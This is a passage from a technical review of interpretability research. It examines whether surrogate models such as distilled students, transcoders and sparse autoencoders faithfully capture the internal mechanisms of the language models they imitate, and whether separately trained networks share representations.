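A surrogate can agree with a model on most cases without reproducing the model's unequal treatment of two groups. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from another, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that reverses 50 of the approvals in the first group and 50 of the rejections in the second approves 250 from each. This removes the gap, but the surrogate still agrees with the model on 900 of 1,000 applicants. A short rule list may not be able to make exactly those changes. But on two real datasets, one about income and one about reoffending,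 Aïvodji and colleagues found high-fidelity rule lists that were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the gap in the original model's decisions instead of the surrogate's. This requires a record of those decisions but no access to the model's internals.

### What distillation preserves

A network trained to copy another may still not match its outputs. Stanton and colleagues trained student networks with the same design as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. Students and teachers agreed on more than 99% of test images when small networks classified handwritten digits. They agreed on less than 80% when the larger ResNet-56 networks classified photographs from 100 categories, even after the team added synthetic images to the students' training data.

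The main problem was that training didn't find weights that matched the teacher. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. The team then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

starting weights = λ × teacher's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

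When λ was 0.25 or less, training still ended in a poor match. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A good solution existed, but training reached it only when it started fairly close to the teacher.

A student model's accuracy does not measure its fidelity to its teacher. Some students in Stanton and colleagues' experiments were more accurate than their teachers, which would have been impossible if they had copied them exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement between students and teachers was always below 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students' performance was only weakly related to their agreement with their teachers, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning.

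Two comparisons of GPT-2 small with a distilled copy, DistilGPT-2, looked inside the networks. The copy has six layers instead of 12. Its makers started it from every second layer of GPT-2, so it had a better chance of keeping GPT-2's mechanisms than a student starting from random weights. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, traced how both models continue number sequences such as 1, 2, 3, 4 when other words separate the numbers. Both had attention heads for three similar jobs, but the copy depended on them much more. The table gives the change in each model's preference for the correct number when the team ablated one of these heads:

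| Job of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Finding the next number | −35% | −78% |

A fourth GPT-2 head, which responded to repeated elements, had no counterpart in the copy. One MLP layer in the copy seemed to combine the work of two in GPT-2. Someone who had studied only DistilGPT-2 could correctly predict that GPT-2 has heads for the three jobs in the table. But they would wrongly expect ablating the last of these heads to destroy most of GPT-2's ability. After that ablation, GPT-2 keeps about two-thirds of its preference for the correct number.

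Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same models on two other tasks. In one, the models should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. GPT-2 did so in 94.0% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 87.3%. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had nearly the same attention patterns as one in layer 9 of GPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams had already matched these two heads as the ones that find the next number. This is good evidence that one component survived in a new position, but weaker evidence that the circuit survived, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test the whole chain from the first year to the answer.

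The other task is to continue a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases. DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names, and the team found no heads in it equivalent to those GPT-2 uses to copy the right name. Here the models' outputs had also diverged, which a simple test on this task would have revealed. An average measure of how well DistilGPT-2 predicts text would not have shown that the problem was with this task.

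Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that distillation preserves circuits that can fit into fewer layers. But both tasks they studied depend on late layers of GPT-2 that the distilled model lacks, and two circuits are too few to predict which kind will survive.

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for internal similarity. It matches each component of the teacher with the most similar one in the student, then compares how much each contributes to the task. They use it to argue that differences in performance are a poor guide to differences in mechanism. But the score seems to overstate similarity. GPT-2 and its student scored 0.92 out of 1 on the task with two names, although Haskins and Adams's results imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have quite different designs and are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77 on number sequences.

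### Many circuits for one behaviour

These failures might seem to result from imperfect matching, but some ambiguity remains even when the outputs match exactly. Consider the XOR function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both versions are correct for all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. When a and b are both 1, the two expressions in brackets are true in the first version and false in the second.

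In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit inside it as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, consistent with its activity and its inputs. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

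They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding steps in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even intervening inside the network did not identify a single mechanism.

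Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that gave the right outputs.

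These numbers are so large partly because the tests were lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answers when run by itself, even if the full network relied mainly on other neurons. A function with two binary inputs also provides very little evidence for choosing between explanations. Language models have a wider range of behavior, which may rule out some alternatives, though their size creates room for others. Still, all 85 XOR circuits are surrogates with perfect fidelity, so fidelity alone can't show which of them the full network depends on.

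Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

### Is it enough to predict new inputs?

Jacob Drori and Georg Lange disagreed on this point in an online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper by Lange and colleagues. Lange and colleagues had built a small network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A surrogate matched the network on all 16 possible inputs but computed the answer directly from the inputs, without the intermediate step.

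Drori asked for evidence that the surrogate would give different outputs on other inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. For him, faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A short calculation shows why his test could work. The network computes a − b − 1 for the first pair and c − d − 1 for the second, and sets negative values to zero. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the first pair gives 2 and the second gives 0. The second layer subtracts 1 from the total and outputs 1, as if both pairs differed, although c and d are equal.

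A one-step surrogate could instead store each correct combination, such as (1, −1, 1, −1), multiply the input by it entry by entry, add up the products and respond only if a total is above 3. This gives the correct output on all 16 original inputs. On the new input, the total for that combination is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, and no other stored combination gives a higher total, so the surrogate outputs 0.

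Lange thought this was an interesting test but not a definition of faithfulness. He pointed out that no input would distinguish between two models that multiply all numbers correctly by different methods. Drori replied that he wouldn't argue about definitions, but cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Drori's standard is enough in principle for someone who will only give the original network new inputs. But nobody can test every input, and success on one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, Friedman and colleagues' all-or-nothing attention matched the original on new bracket structures but not on deeper nesting. Knowing the mechanism can help researchers decide which inputs to try, so it has some value even by Drori's standard.

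Lange's stronger requirement matters to anyone who wants to change the network itself, monitor one of its intermediate steps, or predict the effects of further training.

An experiment could show how often this difference matters. Researchers could take networks whose mechanisms they know and build several surrogates for each, some faithful and some not, that all match the original's outputs on a wide range of inputs. They could then compare how well the surrogates predict the original's outputs on new kinds of input and the effects of ablating or retraining parts of the original. If the unfaithful surrogates usually failed on new inputs as well, broader output tests would catch most of the cases that worry Lange. If they predicted those outputs correctly but not the effects of changing the network, researchers would need evidence of a shared mechanism before using a surrogate to plan such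 changes.

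## Does matching every layer fix the mechanism?

Requiring a transcoder to match every layer, not just the final output, rules out some mechanisms that differ from the original network's. Olah built a very small example to show that a transcoder can meet this requirement and still use a different mechanism.

### A feature for one data point

The original in this example has one layer, which returns the absolute value of each number it receives. It uses two neurons per number:

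y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i))

If x(i) is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. No neuron takes more than one number as input, so each output depends only on the corresponding input.

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this layer on random inputs, in which each number was either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. They learned almost exactly the same units as the original. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), recur until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

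p × ReLU(λ × (p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three inputs, λ sets the feature's scale and b sets the level at which it becomes active. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, because it responds to p and produces p.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. At p, the sum is 3, so the feature's activity is 3 − 2 = 1 and its first three outputs are the correct (1, 1, 1). For an input that starts (1, 1, 0.5) and is otherwise zero, the sum is 2.5 and the activity is 0.5, so the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0.5). The feature treats three unrelated numbers as one pattern, which the original never does.

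The sparsity penalty favours the datapoint feature because it can handle p alone, whereas a transcoder that copies the original's neurons needs three active features there. Using it reduces the penalty only if the three ordinary features stay inactive at p, and in Olah's transcoder they had shifted to do so. For example, the feature for the first number might compute x(1) − 0.5x(2) − 0.5x(3), which is 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 0 at p. With three features like this, the transcoder would give (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) for (1, 1, 0.5). That is closer to the right answer but still wrong, so memorising one input can also distort the features that handle others.

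Olah found that datapoint features depend on both repetition and sparsity pressure, and that the product of the two predicts how strongly the features form. Transcoders for language models probably meet both conditions, since web text repeats licences and legal notices many times. Language models also memorise some passages, so a datapoint feature isn't always a mistake. But the transcoder's output on a repeated passage doesn't show whether the original model memorised it or only the transcoder did.

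### Comparing Jacobians

Small changes to the input can settle the question in Olah's example. The table shows how the first three outputs change when one input rises by 0.1 from its value at p:

| Input raised by 0.1 | Change in the original's outputs | Change in the datapoint feature's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Second | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Third | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |

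A layer's Jacobian records all such effects, per unit of change. For these three numbers, the original's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's has ones everywhere. Both produce the same output at p, but which inputs that output depends on differs between them.

Olah suggests adding this disagreement to the transcoder's training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching. The extra term is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables:

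‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the term is 6. A language model's layer has a Jacobian with millions of entries, which would make this very expensive to calculate. Olah therefore uses an estimate that needs only a random direction v:

K × ‖J_original × v − J_transcoder × v‖²

K is a constant, and the average over many random directions equals the full sum. Suppose K is 1 and v nudges each of the three inputs up or down by 1 at random. The squared difference is 12 when all three nudges have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, as before.

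With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah also describes a loophole in which a transcoder learns features with large weights and strongly negative offsets. These features are barely active, so they incur little penalty, but they still have a large effect on the Jacobian. In a real network, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will show one strong effect and nine weak ones that are by-products of the sharing. Olah would prefer a transcoder to leave out the weak ones. He calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in its claims.

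*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Jacobians to compare transcoders with the layers they replace in an 18-layer language model. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch is structural, because each active feature reads one pattern and writes one. A transcoder with 50 active features can therefore respond to small input changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer may respond in many more.

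They give addition as an example of what can go wrong. Their transcoders had split addition into many features that each store a single fact, for example that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums. If so, the earlier account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 may correctly identify a pathway that works out the last digit, but wrongly describe it as a collection of separate facts.

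Their alternative replaces the layer with a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time:

f(x) = Σ φ(e(t) · x − b(t)) × U(t) × V(t) × x

The first factor determines whether transformation t is active and how strongly. The tables U(t) and V(t) then transform the whole input, so a single active unit can respond to hundreds of kinds of small change to the input. With the same number of active units, this surrogate's Jacobian matched the original's substantially better than a transcoder's did. But the surrogate is harder to interpret. Some transformations had clear roles, while others became active on words such as "is" for no obvious reason.

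### A surrogate that skips a step

Olah's example involves a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder can also go wrong between layers, because its features can write to a later layer's output without using the preceding layer's result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this happens in its example network, which Drori and Lange discussed.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand, so they knew the mechanism exactly. The first layer has four neurons:

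e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The four results therefore add up to 2 when both pairs differ and to 1 or 0 otherwise, so i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The team trained a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The second-layer features of the per-layer transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the original's second layer does. Once the sparsity pressure was high enough, the cross-layer transcoder had no active second-layer features and in effect became a lookup table made of eight first-layer features. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers.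 The other four detected inputs on which one of the pairs matched, and cancelled the corresponding first-layer results.

The error appears when a researcher changes the first layer's results. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If the researcher fixes e at 0, the original's second layer computes 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the answer becomes false. In the cross-layer transcoder, no active feature reads e, so the answer remains true. Someone who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the second layer doesn't need the first layer's results.

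### Why training rewards the shortcut

Lange and colleagues argue that the usual sparsity penalties encourage this kind of shortcut. The penalty on an active feature typically grows with its activity and with the length of its decoder patterns, joined into one long list. For a feature that writes a pattern of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the length of the joined list is

√(1² + 1² + ... + 1²) = √16 = 4

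Sixteen separate features that each wrote one of these patterns at the same activity would have a total penalty of 16. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving computation into early features that write to many layers. Some cross-layer transcoders use TopK instead of a penalty, so they don't penalize the extra patterns.

Networks often repeat the same information over several layers, as in the chain of Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues merged. The discount makes sense there because one feature that writes to all those layers is a fair summary of what they do. But the discount also applies when a later layer turns an earlier result into something new, as in the XOR network, and in that case the summary leaves out a step.

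Shortcuts can become much larger than the original design as problems grow. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the original design would need 20 neurons in its first layer and one in its second, while a lookup table would need an entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs on which every pair differs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this may force transcoders of real language models to keep more of the intermediate steps.

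### Two accounts of the MIT licence

To test whether language models show the same pattern, the team trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoder had similar numbers of active features in every layer, even though the team trained all its layers together to make the comparison fair. This suggests that the imbalance comes from the cross-layer design rather than from GPT-2 itself.

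They also traced 60 prompts through existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. With the per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the top answer. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the influence came from features in the first two layers. Different teams built the two sets of transcoders, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

One prompt led to two incompatible explanations. The team asked how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from the MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software.

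The per-layer transcoders pointed to two groups of features that work together. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb in the same tense. On this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a small amount of memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder also had a feature for "sell", but it drew mainly on first- and second-layer features that identify particular words or are active on almost any text. The team found no counterpart to the verb-list features, and on the cross-layer transcoder's account the model has simply memorised the licence.

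The features for verb lists seem to correspond to something in the model. They became active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 other prompts. Moderately suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it made the model favour words such as "publishing". This is good evidence that the features can influence verb tense in text the model has not memorised. It is weaker evidence that they are necessary for the model's predictions on the MIT licence, because changing activations along a direction can change an answer that the model normally produces another way.

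Lange and colleagues themselves warn that the per-layer account may be wrong. Gemma might look up the licence in its early layers, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be right and the intermediate steps in the per-layer transcoders would be artifacts. Nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, unlike that of the XOR network.

### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising fix to be measuring the length of each layer's decoder pattern separately and adding up the lengths. A feature that writes to 16 layers would then be penalized as much as 16 separate features. They had not tested this. Another researcher who tried it informally on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity was spread across layers.

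A second option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder tables from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and if the network repeats information across more than five layers, several features would be needed to represent it.

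They also suggest penalising large differences in activity between layers, though this could force a transcoder to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. Another possibility is to reward features whose activity tracks that of neurons in the original network. All these changes would make shortcuts less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

### Features that copy neurons

An MLP layer produces its output through its neurons, so researchers can check whether a transcoder's features correspond to those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this for 13 public transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

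In these models, each neuron computes two scores from the layer's input, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the results. Large positive products occur for roughly one input pattern, and large negative products for another. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, each with its own encoder and decoder pattern, which makes neurons directly comparable with transcoder features. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder patterns both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

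Neuron features are a minority, but they are active far more often than other features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, about two-thirds of the way through the model, they made up 9% of features and 64% of activations. Their average share of active features over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and was above 50% for seven of them.

Neuron features also account for most of the match between Jacobians. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this match by flattening each Jacobian into a list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. In Olah's example, the two small tables at p would score 3 / (√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58. Real Jacobians are much larger, so unrelated ones would score close to zero. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about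 0.05.

A transcoder with a few dozen active features could not score 1, because it responds to so few kinds of nudge. But this limit doesn't explain the whole shortfall. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the same number of the original's most active neurons instead, the score in late layers was typically 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

Features that copy neurons match the Jacobian, as expected, because the Jacobian is a sum over neurons. The other features' low score is more informative, because a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should also match part of the Jacobian. Most of these features therefore seem to describe something other than how the layer responds to small changes.

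Neuron features also matter for behaviour in at least one case. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copy these neurons, and removing those features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Less closely matched features wrote to the same part of the layer's output but had no strong effect.

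The remaining features may still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". One transcoder had features that responded most strongly to "red" alone, and their decoder patterns were close to weighted sums of a few neurons' patterns. Transcoders also did much better than single neurons on 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The example that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts as units of its own.

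### Matching a layer's output or its effects

The same study raises a doubt about what transcoders learn when they match a layer's output. In Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. More elaborate corrections reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence.

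A surrogate can therefore match a layer's output more closely without becoming a better guide to the model's predictions. Some of that output apparently makes little difference later in the model, yet a transcoder uses features to reproduce it. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the team trained the corrections partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce layer outputs.

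Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 in the layers they examined. They take this as a sign that the connections across layers may not follow the original model's computation. This fits Lange and colleagues' argument, but the same pattern could also appear in a faithful transcoder, because a feature that correctly summarises similar neurons in several layers would write to many layers and might not closely match any one of those neurons.

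Their other results are also limited to base models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights, mostly English text, and strong activations. Their faithfulness test covers tiny changes to a layer's input, not the larger ones researchers make when they ablate or steer features, so a feature with a poor Jacobian match might still predict the effect of removing a whole concept.

### Training the same surrogate twice

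If a surrogate's features come from the original network, retraining the surrogate should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, so that only their random starting weights differed.

To compare two autoencoders, they paired each feature in one with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder patterns and once for the decoder patterns. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

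Versions of an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Versions of a smaller one on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine versions of the smaller autoencoder, about 35% of the features in a typical version appeared in none of the other eight. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design with a different sparsity penalty was more consistent than the TopK design.

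Some features that appeared only once were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well when the feature would be active. So a clear description is not enough to show that a feature is one of the original network's own units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat these features as a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

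Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a transcoder from a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Increasing the size to a million features, about 30 times as many, little more than doubled the number with a match, to 22,000. That is close to the number of units in the original layer if each neuron is counted twice.

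These figures are for TopK transcoders. The results differed for JumpReLU, another common design, which keeps a feature active only if its score passes a learned threshold. Of its 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these 54,000 are, which leaves the biggest gap in the argument that only neuron features reflect the original. The features may describe real combinations of neurons, or the training method may produce the same artefacts each time.

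The starting weights can also influence which features a transcoder learns. In the TopK transcoders, features that did not match neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions. When the team instead started the encoder patterns at the original network's neurons, the share of features with an encoder at least moderately similar to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner. Transcoders with equally low training loss can therefore have very different features.

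Some of this freedom may be harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features of sparse autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but they tend to lie in the same regions of activation space from one run to the next. Two surveyors might similarly agree on the extent of a field while describing it with different axes, neither of which is part of the field itself.

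This would preserve claims about the region as a whole. If one run finds a feature for legal citations and another splits the same information between two other features, both runs can support the claim that the layer represents legal citations. But a circuit diagram with an arrow from one particular feature to another would change from run to run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report how consistent features are across runs, alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

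### What survives of the layer-matching argument

Fitting a surrogate to a layer's inputs and outputs brings it closer to the layer's mechanism than fitting it to outputs alone. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer* on a five-layer language model they designed to have known, readable units. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output at each position. They trained the model on short children's stories, and its neurons respond to things such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

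They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of these layers, each with 8,192 features, eight active at a time. The transcoder therefore had enough capacity to copy the layer exactly. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output pattern. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder did better in every variation they tried.

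Even under these favourable conditions, the transcoder did not recover the true units. Its error in predicting the layer's output was only 1%, but an average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to two patterns about 45 degrees apart. The average gives rare neurons the same weight as common ones, so the transcoder may have learned the important neurons better than that figure suggests. In an ordinary language model, researchers have no known units to compare with, so an error of 1% would look like an excellent result.

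Unlike a cross-layer transcoder, a per-layer transcoder has to account for each layer's output with features that read the state just before that layer, so it can't move the second layer's work in the XOR network into the first. It can still get the mechanism wrong, because each layer adds to the residual stream. The state before the second layer therefore still contains a, b, c and d, and second-layer features could read those directly and ignore the first layer's results. The per-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained didn't do this, but it could have done so and still matched every output. With either kind of transcoder, researchers need to test on the original network whether one step depends on another.

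Matching every layer therefore makes a transcoder's explanation a hypothesis worth taking seriously, especially when its features recur in a second training run and respond to small perturbations as the original network does. It is much weaker evidence for a feature that appears in only one run, or for the claim that a model has memorised a passage, when that claim rests on the transcoder showing no intermediate steps.

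## Do separately trained networks work the same way inside?

Two transcoders trained on the same layer can end up with quite different features. If two networks trained on similar text differ just as much, a mechanism found in one may be missing from the other. Researchers have compared separately trained networks by their overall representations, individual features and circuits. Agreement is strongest for overall representations and becomes less consistent as the comparison gets more detailed.

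### Which inputs a network treats as similar

Huh and colleagues supported their case for convergence with a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It starts from a shared collection of n items. For each item, researchers list the k other items that each network represents most similarly, then count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

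N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two networks' lists of k neighbours for item i. If k is 10 and the lists share three items, that item scores 0.3. Two networks with identical lists score 1, while unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1), which is roughly 0.01 for ten neighbours in a collection of n = 1,024 items.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more visual tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models, giving the language models captions and the vision models the matching Wikipedia images. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, but overlap reached only 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

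Two networks could get a perfect score and still compute in different ways. One might place huskies near wolves because of the shape of the face, and the other because of snow in the background. If that face shape and snow always appear together in the photographs, the two networks' lists of neighbours could match exactly. The score also doesn't capture how far apart the neighbours are or what later layers do with the information.

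Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two networks' full tables of similarities between items. With a fixed number of items, the CKA score expected by chance rises as the representations get wider. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

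To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their images, and recalculated the best score many times. They took the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items.

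In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even the agreement on neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they set the length of each neighbour list to 1% of the collection, which suggests that the two models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

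They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Earlier, more capable language models had agreed more closely with vision models. The newer models did not continue this trend when ability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued it when ability was measured by text prediction or common sense.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that both criticisms depend partly on how researchers measure agreement. They show that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a CKA trend that remains when researchers compare fixed layers, so they consider convergence in overall distances an open question. They also note that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. This explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. But pairs of language models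 and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same stricter test, so the near-total loss of agreement between text and images probably reflects a real difference.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for a shared structure that does not depend on exact distances. One candidate is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. Networks agree on many of these links, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore adds little to the evidence from neighbour lists.

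Most of this dispute is about comparing text models with image models. Someone who studies an open language model to learn about a closed one is comparing two text models, and the evidence for convergence there is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same category, such as a single breed of dog. The models' rankings of caption similarity correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

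### Neurons shared between networks

Two networks could still encode similar representations in different neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium models. The models had different random starting weights but the same design and training data, which made matches more likely. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

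With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance. The team therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the other models' neurons and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among mixtures

A neuron with averages of 0.75 and 0.20 would have an excess of 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia 160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

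The universal neurons were easier to interpret than most. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current token, and another to medical text. One lowered the probability of numbers that could be years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five models and found that over 80% remained universal at later stages. Although these neurons are few, ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

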